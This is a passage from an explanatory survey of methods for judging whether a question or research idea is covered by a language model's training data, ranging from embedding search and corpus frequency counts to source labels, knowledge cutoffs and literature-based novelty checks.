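The supply of open corpora also depends on a few organisations with limited money. According to 陳's news report *開源AI在美國涼了！Ai2大砍投入資金 核心團隊幾乎全員投奔微軟*, Ai2 cut its spending on open models deeply, and its chief executive and a co-leader of the OLMo project left for Microsoft. The chair of Ai2's board said that a non-profit could hardly rely on donations to compete with companies that spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training. Ai2 has continued its open work and announced another series of releases in November 2026. However, its published corpora only allow exact lookups for the models trained on them.

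A researcher who uses a commercial chatbot can still search an open corpus as a substitute for the chatbot's own training data. Developers draw on much of the same public web, so if her phrase occurs on dozens of pages in the open corpus, the commercial model was probably trained on it too. If the phrase is missing, she learns much less, because the company may have trained on books, journals or newer pages that the open corpus leaves out.

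## Searching the training corpus for similar meaning

An exact search misses text that states the same problem in different words. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched Olmo 3 training data by meaning and collected items that set the same task as questions in two programming tests. They then ran these duplicates through the filters that developers use to keep test questions out of training data. Most of these filters look for matching strings, and no single filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates.

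### Resemblance as a distance

A search by meaning starts by cutting the corpus into passages, because embedding models accept only limited lengths of text. A program embeds each passage as a vector and stores the vector in an index. To check a query, it embeds the query with the same model and looks up the passages whose vectors point in the most similar direction.

Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, and the embedding of the water-use researcher's design was (0.8, 0.6). A passage at (0.6, 0.8) would have a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the design, so the distance would be 0.04. A passage at (0.6, −0.8) would have a similarity of 0 and a distance of 1. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but the calculation is the same.

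Passage length affects the result. A 20-word query may be some distance from a long article that contains it almost word for word, because the article's embedding also reflects the rest of its text. Kirchenbauer and colleagues therefore cut the 134 million documents of the Pile into overlapping runs of 50 words, which gave them about 3.5 billion passages to search.

### The density of the corpus around a question

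The nearest passage might be a fluke, so Kirchenbauer's team used a kernel density estimate, an old statistical tool for measuring how crowded a region is. For a query q and a corpus of n passages with embeddings x₁ to xₙ, it is

$$\text{KDE}(q)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}K_h(x_i,q),\qquad K_h(x,q)=e^{-\lVert x-q\rVert^2/2h^2}$$

The second expression is the Gaussian kernel, one of two kernels tested. Each passage adds an amount that shrinks with distance, and the bandwidth h sets how fast it shrinks. A close paraphrase with a cosine of 0.955 lies at a straight-line distance of 0.3. It adds 0.011 when h is 0.1 and 0.84 when h is 0.5. A loosely related passage with a cosine of 0.5 adds practically nothing when h is 0.1 but 0.14 when h is 0.5, so at the larger bandwidth seven such passages would outweigh the paraphrase. The choice of h therefore determines whether the score measures near-copies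 or general coverage.

In the first test, in 2024, researchers had GPT-4 Turbo write three paraphrases of each of the 1,000 MMLU exam questions. They mixed different numbers of these paraphrases, with or without an exact copy of the question, into about 100,000 practice questions and trained Llama 2 7B on each mixture for two passes. According to their regression, an exact copy raised the odds of a correct answer by about 87%, and paraphrases raised them too. Density, which they computed without running the trained model, also predicted accuracy (p < 0.001).

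That was an easy case, since the planted texts were much closer to the questions than ordinary training data would be. For natural variation, Kirchenbauer and colleagues turned to Pythia 6.9B and the Pile. They couldn't sum over 3.5 billion passages for every query, so they combined the k = 1,000 nearest passages with a random sample of 10,000 others:

$$z=\frac{k}{n}\,z_{\text{near}}+\frac{n-k}{n}\,z_{\text{random}}$$

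With these numbers, the nearest passages get a weight of about 3 in 10 million, so the total reflects almost only the random sample. The researchers therefore reported the two parts separately. For text from the Pile, higher density among the nearest passages was associated with lower perplexity (the exponential of the loss, so lower means less surprising), while higher density in the random sample was associated with slightly higher perplexity, possibly because a text fairly close to random passages is often not especially close to any passage.

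Results for questions from outside the Pile were mixed. On MMLU, density among the nearest passages had no detectable relation to the perplexity of the question (p = 0.95), but the correct answer had slightly lower perplexity where density was higher. On another set of 10,000 questions, density predicted the perplexity of the question but not of the answer.

Perplexity is a different measure from accuracy, and a direct test found no link between similarity and accuracy. In *Data Similarity is Not Enough to Explain Language Model Performance*, Yauney, Reif and Mimno (2023) found the closest document in the entire Pile for each question in a varied set of benchmarks. Pythia 6.9B did no better on questions with closer matches, and across whole tasks the correlation between similarity and score was 0.08. The model could also tell which of two forums a post came from, but it was at chance when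 asked whether a post was written before or after noon, though the text was about equally close to the corpus in both tasks.

Yauney's team acknowledge that their benchmarks may all have been so close to the corpus that the remaining differences in similarity didn't matter. Similarity did track performance when they translated the same task into languages rare in the training data. Their models were also small by current standards.

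The two studies are compatible if training on the same problem helps a model and training on generally similar text adds little. Spiesberger and colleagues tested roughly this on MBPP, a set of short programming problems. Olmo 3 scored 46.4% before further training and 48.8% after training on texts close to the problems in embedding space that weren't duplicates. Training on reworded duplicates of half the problems raised the score to 55.1% on that half and 53.6% on the other. The standard errors are about 3.4 points, so this is modest evidence. The gap was much larger on MuSR, a set of reasoning puzzles, where duplicates added about 20 points and similar texts added almost nothing. But the closest texts they could find for MuSR had a cosine similarity of only about 0.4, so those texts weren't very similar.

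### Calibrating against human writing

Davydov and colleagues made the most complete attempt so far to measure a text's semantic distance from an entire pretraining corpus. They indexed the corpora of SmolLM and SmolLM2, two families of small open models, in 512-token passages, and released about 20 terabytes of passages and index files. They score a text in three steps.

The method first embeds the text and retrieves the 100 nearest passages from the corpus. It then cuts the text and the passages into chunks of k tokens, with k between 50 and 500. A slower model, ColBERTv2, compares the chunks token by token, and each chunk of the text keeps its highest score. In more than 700 cases, this reranking moved the passage that had ranked second in the first search to the top.

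Finally, they divide by the typical score of comparable human writing from outside the corpus. For a chunk c with candidate passages P, the result is

$$\text{calibrated score}=\frac{\max_{p\in P}S(c,p)}{\tilde{\mu}_H^{(k)}}$$

where S is ColBERTv2's score and μ̃ is the median for human chunks of the same length and kind. A score of 1 means that the chunk is as close to the corpus as unseen human writing usually is, and a lower score means it is more novel. The median over all chunks, calculated at each length, gives what they call a novelty profile.

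The division is necessary because raw scores aren't comparable. Scores for human text from outside the corpus varied systematically with its length and subject, which wouldn't happen if similarity measured only reuse. There are only so many ways to write out that 480 miles at 30 miles an hour takes 16 hours, so two solutions will look alike even if neither writer saw the other's. The search tool also adds bias, because it tends to rank a sentence near the start of a passage higher than the same sentence near the end.

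Suppose a model's maths solution has a raw score of 24 and its forum post has 18, while human solutions typically score 25 and human posts 15. The solution appears closer to the corpus on raw scores. Dividing each score by the typical human score gives calibrated scores of 0.96 and 1.2, so the post now appears closer.

On open-ended text, SmolLM scored about 1 when it continued a human document, and SmolLM2 scored slightly higher. Both scored higher when they wrote without a prompt, though their scores generally fell as the chunks got longer. Davydov and colleagues conclude that models draw on their training data over much longer stretches than word matching had suggested. The unprompted text supports this more strongly than the continuations do, since people who weren't drawing on the corpus also score about 1.

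Similarity to the corpus also varied by subject. Correct solutions to school maths problems were close to it, while rewritten texts and correct answers to TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, were further away.

Davydov's team also report that instruction tuning, the later training that teaches a model to follow requests, makes its answers more novel. This held for SmolLM2 on all three kinds of task but not consistently for the first SmolLM. However, the index covers only the pretraining data, so it can miss phrases the model learned in later training. When asked how many people were in its family, the base version of SmolLM2 replied "I have no comment" and scored 4.18. The tuned version apologised that, as an AI, it had no personal experiences, and scored 0.52, although that apology is a stock chatbot phrase it learned in later training. Some of the novelty they credit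 to instruction tuning is probably text from training data they didn't search.

### Scoring a single query

The same calculation can score a query instead of an answer. The water-use researcher could retrieve 100 passages for her description, rerank them, and divide the resulting score by the median score for proposals that people wrote after the corpus was complete. But Davydov and colleagues built the method to compare sets of outputs, and they warn against using it to identify memorised text.

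A threshold of 1 would not work because, by construction, half of the human chunks used for calibration score above the median, and none of them are in the corpus. If she instead called a design familiar only when it scored above 95% of unseen proposals, she would rarely mistake an unseen proposal for a familiar one, but she might miss many designs that the corpus contains in other words. To find out how many, she would need a set of designs known to be in the corpus. The scores also depend on which human text is used for calibration. When the researchers switched to a different set of approved answers for TruthfulQA, the scale of the scores changed and two of the models swapped ranks.

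Nonsense also counts as new, because a sentence like "Households will text the Tuesday of their water" is far from anything in the corpus. So is a sensible design described in very odd phrasing. Davydov's team dealt with this for benchmark answers by keeping only the correct ones. A query has no correct answer to check, so somebody would first have to judge whether it makes sense. Even the filter for answers let through a doubtful case. When asked what happens if you swallow gum, the tuned SmolLM2 warned of a blocked digestive system. Its answer scored as highly novel, although the reference answer is that gum passes through.

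Some evidence suggests that the scores match human judgement. One person compared 149 pairs of answers and agreed with the method 83% of the time about which was more novel. Those pairs came from two models that the method rated very differently, so agreement would probably be lower when the scores are closer.

Spiesberger and colleagues offer a better guide to what a given similarity means for a single item. They took texts from the 0.1% of the corpus closest to each test problem and had another language model judge whether each text was a duplicate of the problem. The model judged 60% to 85% of the texts with a cosine similarity above 0.8 to be duplicates, and almost none of those at the low end of the range. These figures come from one embedding model and two programming tests, so they may not apply to proposals for field experiments. Checking only the nearest match would also miss many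 duplicates. In one of the tests, only 28.4% of problems had a duplicate as their closest match, but 75.9% had one in the top 100.

Distance may be more useful for deciding whether to believe a model's confidence. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten open models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions, and measured how far each new question was from the training questions D:

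$$d_k(q,D)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{x\in N_k(q,D)}\bigl(1-\cos(q,x)\bigr)$$

Here N_k is the set of the k = 100 nearest training questions. When a query was close to those questions, the models' confidence tracked their accuracy. For more distant queries, it tracked how consistently the model would pick the same option, which can be wrong every time. A large distance would therefore be a reason to discount the model's confidence. However, these distances were to fine-tuning questions, and nobody knows whether the same rule would work with a pretraining corpus.

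### Similar texts, different problems

In one hypothetical design, a researcher randomly assigns 400 households to receive either messages about their neighbours' water use or nothing. In another, she assigns 40 streets of ten households each, and everyone on a street gets the same treatment. Descriptions of the two designs could share nearly every word, so their embeddings would probably be very close.

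They need different statistics. Households on the same street tend to have similar gardens and similar weather, so ten of them carry less information than ten scattered households. If ρ is the correlation between households on a street and m is the number per street, the effective sample size is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

With ρ = 0.1, the 400 households in design B provide only as much information as about 210 independent ones. Suppose the messages are estimated to cut consumption by 3%, and the analysis for design A gives a standard error of 1.3 percentage points. The estimate is then 2.3 standard errors from zero, which most researchers would call significant. The correct standard error for design B is about 1.8 points, which puts the same estimate only 1.7 standard errors from zero. A model trained on hundreds of studies like design A could analyse design B incorrectly,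 and a similarity score would not reveal that risk.

Nobody seems to have measured this particular pair, but similar pairs have been measured in mathematics. Rashid and Kellis (2026), in *Retrieved but not ranked*, searched 117,088 problems from *MathNet* (2026), a benchmark that includes rewritten versions of competition problems and decoys that look the same but differ mathematically. In one case, a copy of the problem with a single inequality reversed had a cosine similarity of 0.860 to the original. The true equivalent, with its variables renamed, had 0.821 and ranked fourth. When the problems were heavily rewritten, neither of the two embedding models ranked the right one first in any of 500 searches. The benchmark's designers included the decoys to cause such errors, so the errors should be less common in a natural corpus.

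The same weakness appears without deliberate traps. Rashid and Kellis also searched records of a simulated agent doing household chores for other examples of the same kind of chore. The better of their embedding models put a correct match first 75.4% of the time. When a correct match had to involve a different object and a different container, the figure fell to 11.0%, below the 14.1% expected from guessing. The model was matching the objects and not the procedure. For the water-use researcher, this suggests that a search would find plenty about households, neighbours and text messages, but that how she assigns them would have little effect on the results.

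Small edits that alter or reverse a claim can also barely change its embedding. In an example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), a long sentence had a cosine similarity of 0.98 with its negation, but 0.96 with a version that added two harmless words. The 13 embedding models in *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (2025) averaged 0.54 on a test of numerical details where guessing would score 0.5. *Testing the Validity of Embedding-Based Similarity and Clustering for Handwritten Physics Solutions* (2026) describes correct physics statements whose embeddings were near those of similarly worded flawed statements rather than those of other correct ones.

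Embeddings also fail in the opposite way, by separating texts that mean the same thing. Ye, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Does My Embedding Reflect That A = B?*, collected 270 pairs of equivalent mathematical statements from different fields, such as set theory and category theory. The best existing model ranked a statement's equivalent first in only 25% of cases, though it ranked it in the top 20 in 89%. An economist's version of the water-use design could be just as hard to find from a psychologist's description.

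Better training helps a little. Ye's team raised the 25% to 28.9% with a model they trained on paired formal and informal statements. But there may be a limit to what training can do. *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (Weller, Boratko and colleagues, 2025) shows that the length of the embedding restricts which combinations of documents a search can return.

A more promising remedy is to have a language model read the retrieved passages and pick out the one that matches. In the mathematics test, models picked out the right problem in between 5% and 63% of the cases where it was in the top ten but not first. The model that did best on lightly rewritten problems did worst on heavily rewritten ones. In one setting, one model also gained more on famous competition problems, possibly because some of them were in its own training data, an advantage it would not have with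 an unpublished design.

### The cost of checking every query

Most of the computation goes into embedding the corpus, before the first query. Davydov and colleagues used about 8,000 hours on H100 graphics processors to embed the two SmolLM corpora, which would cost roughly $16,000 at an assumed $2 an hour. Spiesberger's team used a larger embedding model and needed about two days on eight H100s for 260 gigabytes of text. At that rate, ten terabytes would take nearly 15,000 H100-hours. Switching to a better embedding model means embedding the whole corpus again. Rashid and Kellis found that two installations of the same model returned different top-ten lists often enough to change the results on heavily rewritten problems, so even these may not be interchangeable.

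Each check takes little computing by comparison. All the TruthfulQA results for SmolLM and SmolLM2 took about 1.5 hours on graphics processors and 30 hours on ordinary processors. They cover roughly 1,900 model answers, so each answer took about 3 seconds of graphics processing and 1 minute of ordinary processing. At that rate, a service with a million queries a day would need around 800 graphics-processor hours and 16,000 ordinary-processor hours daily. That is probably an overestimate, since the researchers scored each answer at several chunk lengths and weren't trying to build a fast product. Having a language model read the candidates would cost extra. Rashid and Kellis spent $17.24 on 4,338 model calls, or about 0.4 cents each, and at that price a million queries would cost about $4,000.

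A developer could save money by searching for near-matches in wording before using the embedding search. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026) describes a tool that searches trillion-token corpora and lets similar words match, and it lists 36 test questions that only this looser search flagged as possibly present in the corpus. The tool would catch "families" in place of "households", but it would be less likely to find a design that somebody had described from scratch in another field's vocabulary. The developer would therefore still need the embedding search for queries where the first search found nothing.

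## Corpus counts, source labels and dates supplied to the model

A search by meaning returns passages that somebody still has to read to judge how close they are to the query. Counting requires less judgement. A program can look up how often a name occurs in the training corpus and use the number to decide whether the model needs outside help. Developers can also label each training text with the website it came from, or tell the model when its training data ends.

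### Rare names and wrong answers

In 2023 Kandpal and colleagues found that language models answer questions less accurately when the people, places or things involved are rare in the training corpus. *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection* describes this relationship as causal. In the same year, Mallen and colleagues examined retrieving documents only for questions about less popular subjects and letting the model answer the rest from memory. Both studies used models that are now very old.

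The pattern also appears in a somewhat newer model. In *QuCo-RAG*, Min, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo-2, whose training corpus of about 4 trillion tokens is public, on 1,000 questions that each required combining several facts. Without retrieval, the model answered 12.5% of questions correctly when the names in a question occurred 50 times or fewer on average in the corpus, and 25.2% when the names were more common.

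Accuracy changed little once the average number of occurrences exceeded 50. It was 27.3% for averages between 51 and 100, and 25.9% for averages over 5,000. Using these frequency bands to predict which questions the model would get right would give an AUROC of about 0.60. A corpus can mention a film thousands of times and hardly ever mention the director's mother, so a common name does not guarantee that the fact in question appeared in the model's training data.

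### Checking names, then pairs of names

Min and colleagues built a system that uses these counts to decide when to search Wikipedia. Earlier systems relied on signals from the model itself, such as its uncertainty about the next token. In one example, such a system flagged the "II" in a film title as doubtful but missed a wrong director's name.

Before the model writes anything, QuCo-RAG counts how often each name in the question occurs in the corpus. If the average count is below 1,000, it searches Wikipedia and gives the model the top three passages along with the question.

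After each sentence the model writes, QuCo-RAG runs a pair check. A small extra model breaks the sentence into claims, each consisting of two entities and a relation, such as a film, "directed by" and a person. An entity here can be a date as well as a name. QuCo-RAG then counts how often the two entities occur within 1,000 tokens of each other in the corpus. If they never do, it searches Wikipedia and has the model rewrite the sentence. For a question with names e₁ to eₘ and a sentence whose claims have the form (h, r, t), the two conditions for searching are

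$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\text{freq}(e_j)<1000,\qquad \min_{(h,r,t)}\text{cooc}(h,t)=0$$

where freq counts occurrences of a name and cooc counts the stretches of text that contain both h and t.

Suppose a user asks who the mother of the director of *Polish-Russian War* is. The film's title is rare, so the name check triggers a search, and the model correctly names the director as Xawery Żuławski. It then invents a mother called Anna Żuławski. Those two names never occur near each other in the corpus, so QuCo-RAG leaves out the invented name, searches for "Xawery Żuławski mother" and finds the right answer, Małgorzata Braunek. A rival system that put a wrong director's name in its query retrieved irrelevant documents.

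The table shows the percentage of answers that exactly matched the reference answer on 2WikiMultihopQA, the question set described above. "Own" means the counts came from the model's own training corpus. For the other models, Min and colleagues used OLMo-2's corpus as a stand-in.

| Model | Corpus | No retrieval | Best other method | QuCo-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 7B | own | 20.1 | 25.3 | 32.7 |
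| OLMo-2 13B | own | 28.5 | 29.7 | 41.7 |
| OLMo-2 32B | own | 33.3 | 37.4 | 46.8 |
| Llama-3 8B | stand-in | 29.5 | 33.5 | 38.4 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | stand-in | 26.4 | 35.9 | 50.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | stand-in | 54.7 | 60.0 | 64.6 |
| GPT-5-chat | stand-in | 50.1 | 51.0 | 59.7 |

With the OLMo-2 models, QuCo-RAG averaged between 1.70 and 4.47 searches per question, depending on the model and the set of questions. The highest average came from the 7B model on HotpotQA, another set of questions that require combining facts. That result may be a fluke, since a separate run with the same settings averaged 2.70.

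On 2WikiMultihopQA, QuCo-RAG made about 2.5 searches per question, roughly twice as many as most of the systems that use the model's own signals. Extra searching can't explain the whole improvement, because a system that searched after every sentence made about five searches per question with the 7B model and got only 21.1% right. But QuCo-RAG also searches for different things than the other systems do, so these comparisons don't show how much of the improvement is due to the counts.

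The pair check seems to matter more than the name check. Removing it lowered the 7B model's accuracy by 5.1 percentage points, compared with 2.5 for the name check. The exact threshold for a rare name hardly matters. Accuracy stayed between 32.2% and 32.7% as Min and colleagues raised the threshold from 1,000 to 10 million, which should trigger a search for nearly every question. Some evidence still suggests that searching selectively helps. With the pair check turned off, a system that searched only when the names were rare answered 27.6% of questions correctly, compared with 23.7% for a simpler system that always searched once.

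### What the pair check misses

Two names can occur together in the corpus even if a claim about them is false. If a model names one of a film's actors as its director, the claim will pass the check because the corpus mentions the actor and the film together.

Min and colleagues measured how often this happens by having another language model mark the false sentences in 200 wrong answers from each of the two question sets. The pair check had flagged 51.9% of those sentences on HotpotQA and 47.0% on 2WikiMultihopQA. Most of the false sentences it missed stated the wrong relation between two entities that do occur together. The sample contained only wrong answers, so it doesn't show how often the check flags true sentences.

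Searching the corpus for the whole claim, with the two entities and the relation joined into one string, raised the share of false sentences flagged to about 80% and improved accuracy by just over 2 points. But it also increased the number of searches by 39% to 51%, and many of the extra searches were probably unnecessary, since a string such as "Xawery Żuławski mother Małgorzata Braunek" may not occur anywhere even though the claim is true.

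Exact matching causes other false alarms. The corpus might link a person to "New York City" many times but never to "NYC". It also can't contain pairs that first became connected after the developers collected it, such as a new company and its founder. In these cases, the result is usually just an unnecessary search.

The water-use experiment is a harder case for QuCo-RAG. Her description contains no rare names, and a draft prediction would probably pair "text messages" with "water consumption", which surely occur together somewhere in 4 trillion tokens. It would quite possibly treat both the question and the prediction as well covered. It can't count how often studies sent messages on randomly chosen days unless those studies used the same words.

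On PubMedQA, a set of questions from biomedical research, QuCo-RAG did raise the 7B model's accuracy from 55.2% to 66.4%, with an average of 0.93 searches per question. But for that test it searched abstracts from PubMed, a database of medical papers. Those probably include the studies the questions came from, and no such abstract would exist for a question about an experiment that nobody has run.

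### Counting in another model's corpus

QuCo-RAG improved every model in the table, including those whose developers keep their training data private. Min and colleagues attribute this to overlap between large corpora, which they infer rather than measure for the models they tested.

Another possible explanation is that the pair check works as a fact check against a very large body of text. If a director and his supposed mother never appear near each other in 4 trillion tokens, she probably isn't his mother, regardless of what the model was trained on. The check would be just as useful for correcting answers, but it wouldn't reveal anything about the model's training data.

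One test would be to count pairs in the training corpora of two open models trained on different data. If counts from a model's own corpus predicted its errors better than counts from the other corpus, the counts would be at least partly measuring exposure. If both predicted its errors equally well, the fact-check explanation would be more plausible.

### Counting words instead of names

Some questions contain no useful name. "Which play features 'To be or not to be'?", for example, depends on a phrase of very common words. *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection* therefore uses RedPajama-INCITE, a family of small open models, and counts n-grams of one to five tokens in its training corpus of 1.3 trillion tokens.

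On general-knowledge questions, the frequency of a question's n-grams predicted whether the model would answer correctly, with an AUROC of about 0.6. This is close to the figure for QuCo-RAG's frequency bands, although the models, questions and counts were different. When the researchers gave the model a passage containing the answer, the question's n-gram counts had no measurable relation to accuracy.

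The model's answers that were very common in the corpus were often wrong, because many were stock phrases. Among less common answers, the more frequent ones were slightly more likely to be correct.

The researchers then tested whether counts add any information to the answer's log-probability. They trained decision trees, which classify cases with a series of yes-or-no questions, to separate right answers from wrong ones. Half the answers in each test were wrong, so guessing would have an accuracy of 0.5. On the NQ-Open question set, a tree up to seven levels deep had an accuracy of 0.552 when it used only the answer's log-probability. Adding the counts and the question's log-probability raised the accuracy to 0.733.

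The tree is a poor baseline for judging this apparently large improvement. Simply accepting answers above a log-probability threshold gave an accuracy of 0.642, with a standard deviation of 0.126 across five runs. The reported averages are consistent with test sets of only about 33 questions each. The result also depended on how the researchers used the counts. When they converted the counts into the probabilities of a simple n-gram model, the tree's accuracy was 0.612. On TriviaQA, a larger set of questions, adding the raw counts raised the tree's accuracy by only two points, from 0.758 to 0.778.

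The improvement on NQ-Open is probably not pure noise. Under a looser definition of a correct answer, the same kind of tree improved from 0.509 to 0.636, with much less variation between runs. But some of the improvement came from spotting formatting errors. One tree used the counts to isolate 57 wrong answers, and in the examples the researchers give, the model had printed only the label for a new question instead of an answer. Catching these errors is useful but has little to do with whether the corpus covers the subject.

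### Source labels in training

Counts come from an index outside the model. Developers can also put information about sources into the training texts so that the model learns it.

Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, put the address of the source website, such as en.wikipedia.org, before each document for the first 90% of training. They left the addresses out for the last 10% so that the model would also work without them. With this method, which they call MeCo, a model with 1.6 billion parameters averaged 56.7% on ten standard tests after training on 160 billion tokens. A model trained without addresses needed 240 billion tokens to reach the same average. The researchers trained each model only once, but found improvements for four model sizes and three corpora.

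The labels help the model learn, but they don't give it a record of its sources. Gao and colleagues replaced each address with a random string and got the same average of 56.7%, which suggests that the labels work by showing which documents belong together. The training procedure also ignored the model's predictions of the labels, so the model got no practice at naming a source.

A user can put a web address before a prompt to influence the answer, even if the website doesn't exist. Gao and colleagues devised addresses to suit each test, including the fictitious www.factquizmaster.com, and the average score rose from 56.7% to 57.2%. A model's response to a fictitious address doesn't show whether that address, or anything like it, was in its training data.

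Source labels can also make a model worse at recognising what kind of text it is reading. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues, 2025) studied this with artificial languages. Each language's grammar had five levels of rules with two alternatives at each level, giving 32 possible grammars. During training, half the sequences came with labels for some or all of the five choices. The researchers then gave the models the unlabelled start of a sequence and measured how often the models completed it grammatically.

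A model trained without labels succeeded 81.0% of the time after seeing five tokens, while a model trained with labels for all five levels never succeeded. After 25 tokens, the success rates were 81.6% and 83.0%. The fully labelled model probably failed after five tokens because its activations at that point contained almost no information about which grammar it was seeing, according to classifiers trained on the models' activations. It had apparently learned to depend on the labels and needed more text without them.

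This is a concern for anyone who wants a model to judge how familiar a query is, because queries are usually short and have no source label. However, real sentences contain many more clues than strings from an artificial grammar. Higuchi and colleagues also mixed labelled and unlabelled sequences throughout training, while Gao and colleagues finished with unlabelled text, which may reduce the problem.

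### Teaching a model to name a document

Khalifa and colleagues trained a model to give the source of its answer. They made up 100,000 short documents containing facts about fictitious people, with each fact in only one document. In the version that worked best, the document's identifier followed every sentence. They then used questions about half the documents to teach the model to answer and then cite the identifier, and tested it on questions about the other half.

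The 1.1-billion-parameter model answered 88.8% of the test questions correctly. It had to choose each source identifier from memory, among 100,000 documents. For the correct answers, its first choice was right 47.3% of the time, so it gave both the right answer and the right source for about 42% of questions. When the identifier appeared only once, at the start or end of a document, the model learned to answer questions but was poor at citing sources. Having it recite the rest of the document before the identifier largely solved this.

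These identifiers come closer to describing the training data than website addresses do, because a correct one points to a document the user could check. But they don't show how many other documents cover the subject. The model also can't indicate that there is no source, because at each step the program allows only characters that continue an existing identifier. It would therefore have to cite a document even when asked about the water-use experiment.

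A low probability for the best identifier might serve as a warning that no document fits. Khalifa and colleagues didn't test this, because every question in their test had a source in the corpus. To offer such a warning, a developer would need to include questions without sources in both training and testing. The method would also have to work on real documents, many of which repeat the same facts.

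### One date for the whole corpus

The simplest label is the knowledge cutoff. A developer can state it in the system prompt, the instructions a chatbot receives before the user's first message. This is more reliable than letting the model infer the date. One OLMo model gave the wrong cutoff, probably because it had inferred it.

If a model is given an accurate training cutoff, it can infer that it hasn't trained on anything published later, but not that it has trained on everything published earlier or on the latest version of a document that changed over time. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone who uses a model for tax advice. The model might have a stated cutoff in 2023 but have learned mainly from the 2022 tax code.

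To measure such gaps, they define the effective cutoff for a source as the date of the version that the model predicts best. They collected monthly versions of about 5,000 frequently edited Wikipedia articles, from April 2016 to April 2023, and calculated each model's perplexity on the start of every version. After discarding the most extreme values, they averaged the rest for each month m and took the month with the lowest average:

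$$\text{effective cutoff}=\arg\min_{m}\overline{\text{PPL}}(m)$$

Pythia and two other models trained on the Pile had their lowest perplexity on Wikipedia versions from March 2020, the date of the copy in that corpus. RedPajama's training data included a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, but the model's perplexity was lowest on versions from mid-2019, almost four years earlier.

Cheng and colleagues searched the training data to find out why. For each article, they looked up similar documents in the corpus and matched each document to the monthly version of the article that differed from it by the fewest edits. More than 80% of the Wikipedia text they found in RedPajama's data came from versions older than 2023. Most of it was in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that developers use heavily. A new release of this archive contains many old pages, including copies of Wikipedia articles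 on other websites.

Developers' duplicate filters often miss copies with small differences. One corpus retained two documents that differed only in their spacing. The developers of another excluded every page from Wikipedia's own website, but it still contained Wikipedia articles from elsewhere.

Removing duplicates can also make the effective cutoff earlier. The Pile deliberately includes its Wikipedia copy three times. When the Pythia team removed repeated text and retrained the model, the sharp minimum in March 2020 disappeared and the best match was an older version of Wikipedia. The extra copies had outweighed the old text from the web.

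A model may know about events after its effective cutoff. RedPajama predicts articles from 2019 better, but it may still have learned facts from 2022. Cheng and colleagues also rescaled each model's perplexities to run from 0 to 1, which makes a small difference between months look as big as a large one. Their results are good evidence about which versions were most common in the corpus, but weaker evidence about which facts a model will get wrong.

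The models in that study are old, and there is little comparable evidence for recent ones. *LLMLagBench* (2025) asks models about events from different periods and looks for a drop in answer quality. xAI's Grok-4 answered well for events from 2021 to late 2024. For later events, its scores fell as it refused many more questions, so the benchmark puts its earliest likely cutoff at late 2024. This method can't easily distinguish a lack of knowledge from a learned tendency to refuse questions about recent events. The cutoff it estimates is also for news events, and may differ from the cutoff for scientific papers or laws.

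Suppose the system prompt of the water-use researcher's chatbot gives a cutoff of January 2026. She can be fairly sure that the model didn't train on a similar study that first appeared in March 2026. The date is much less help with a 2021 working paper that reported a 5% fall in consumption, which its authors corrected to 2% in 2024. The corpus may contain a dozen copies of the working paper and only one of the correction, and the developer would have to count the copies of each to warn her about this.

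## Checking a research idea against the published literature

A chatbot with a search tool can find a study that appeared after its knowledge cutoff. Searching is a better way for a researcher to check whether someone has already run her experiment than asking the chatbot about its training data. But today's web and databases differ from the training corpus, so a paper can be in either one without being in the other.

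### Searchable and trained-on

| In the training corpus | Found by search now | Example | What the model should infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | A famous study that compared neighbours' energy use | The idea is not new, and the document is a check on the model's memory |
| Yes | No | A proposal on a blog that has since closed | The idea may be old, but any memory of it needs outside confirmation |
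| No | Yes | A study that appeared after the knowledge cutoff | The idea is not new, and only the document can supply the results |
| No | No | A design in a colleague's private notes, or one that nobody has thought of | The idea may be new, but the search can't confirm it |

The model can't tell which row applies because it sees only the search results. If the search finds a matching study, the model can report that the idea has already been studied and answer from the document, whether or not it trained on that study. The document is more reliable than the model's memory, which may come from an earlier version of the study. If the study appeared after the training cutoff, anything the model seems to remember about it can only be a guess.

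A search that finds nothing is harder to interpret. Suppose the water-use researcher's chatbot finds no earlier study but describes in detail a blog post that proposed sending messages on random days. The post may have existed and disappeared, or the chatbot may have invented it. The chatbot should say that its memory is unconfirmed and suggest looking in a web archive. If it remembers no earlier work either, it can truthfully report only that it found no earlier study and where it looked.

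One good match shows that an idea is old. A failed search only makes it more likely that the idea is new, and how much depends on how often the search would have found an earlier version if one existed. Many searches of paper databases cover only titles and abstracts, so they can miss an earlier study that sent its messages on random days but mentioned this only in the methods section.

### The novelty check in the AI Scientist

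The AI Scientist, a program that the Tokyo company Sakana announced in 2024, carries out machine-learning research from the idea to the finished manuscript. It checks whether an idea is new before running any experiments. A language model writes a query for Semantic Scholar, a free database of papers, and gets back up to 10 results with their titles, authors, dates, citation counts and abstracts. It can repeat the search with new queries for up to 10 rounds. If it finds no clear match, it labels the idea novel.

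Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025), in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, independently tested the AI Scientist, using GPT-4o as the language model. They asked it for ways to reduce the energy use of recommender systems, which suggest films or products to users. They gave it two example ideas, and it generated ten more. It labelled all 12 as novel.

At least four of the ideas were already well known. One was micro-batching, or processing training examples in smaller groups. Another was e-fold cross-validation, which saves energy by adjusting how many rounds of testing a model goes through. Beel and colleagues had supplied the e-fold idea themselves and knew of recent papers on it.

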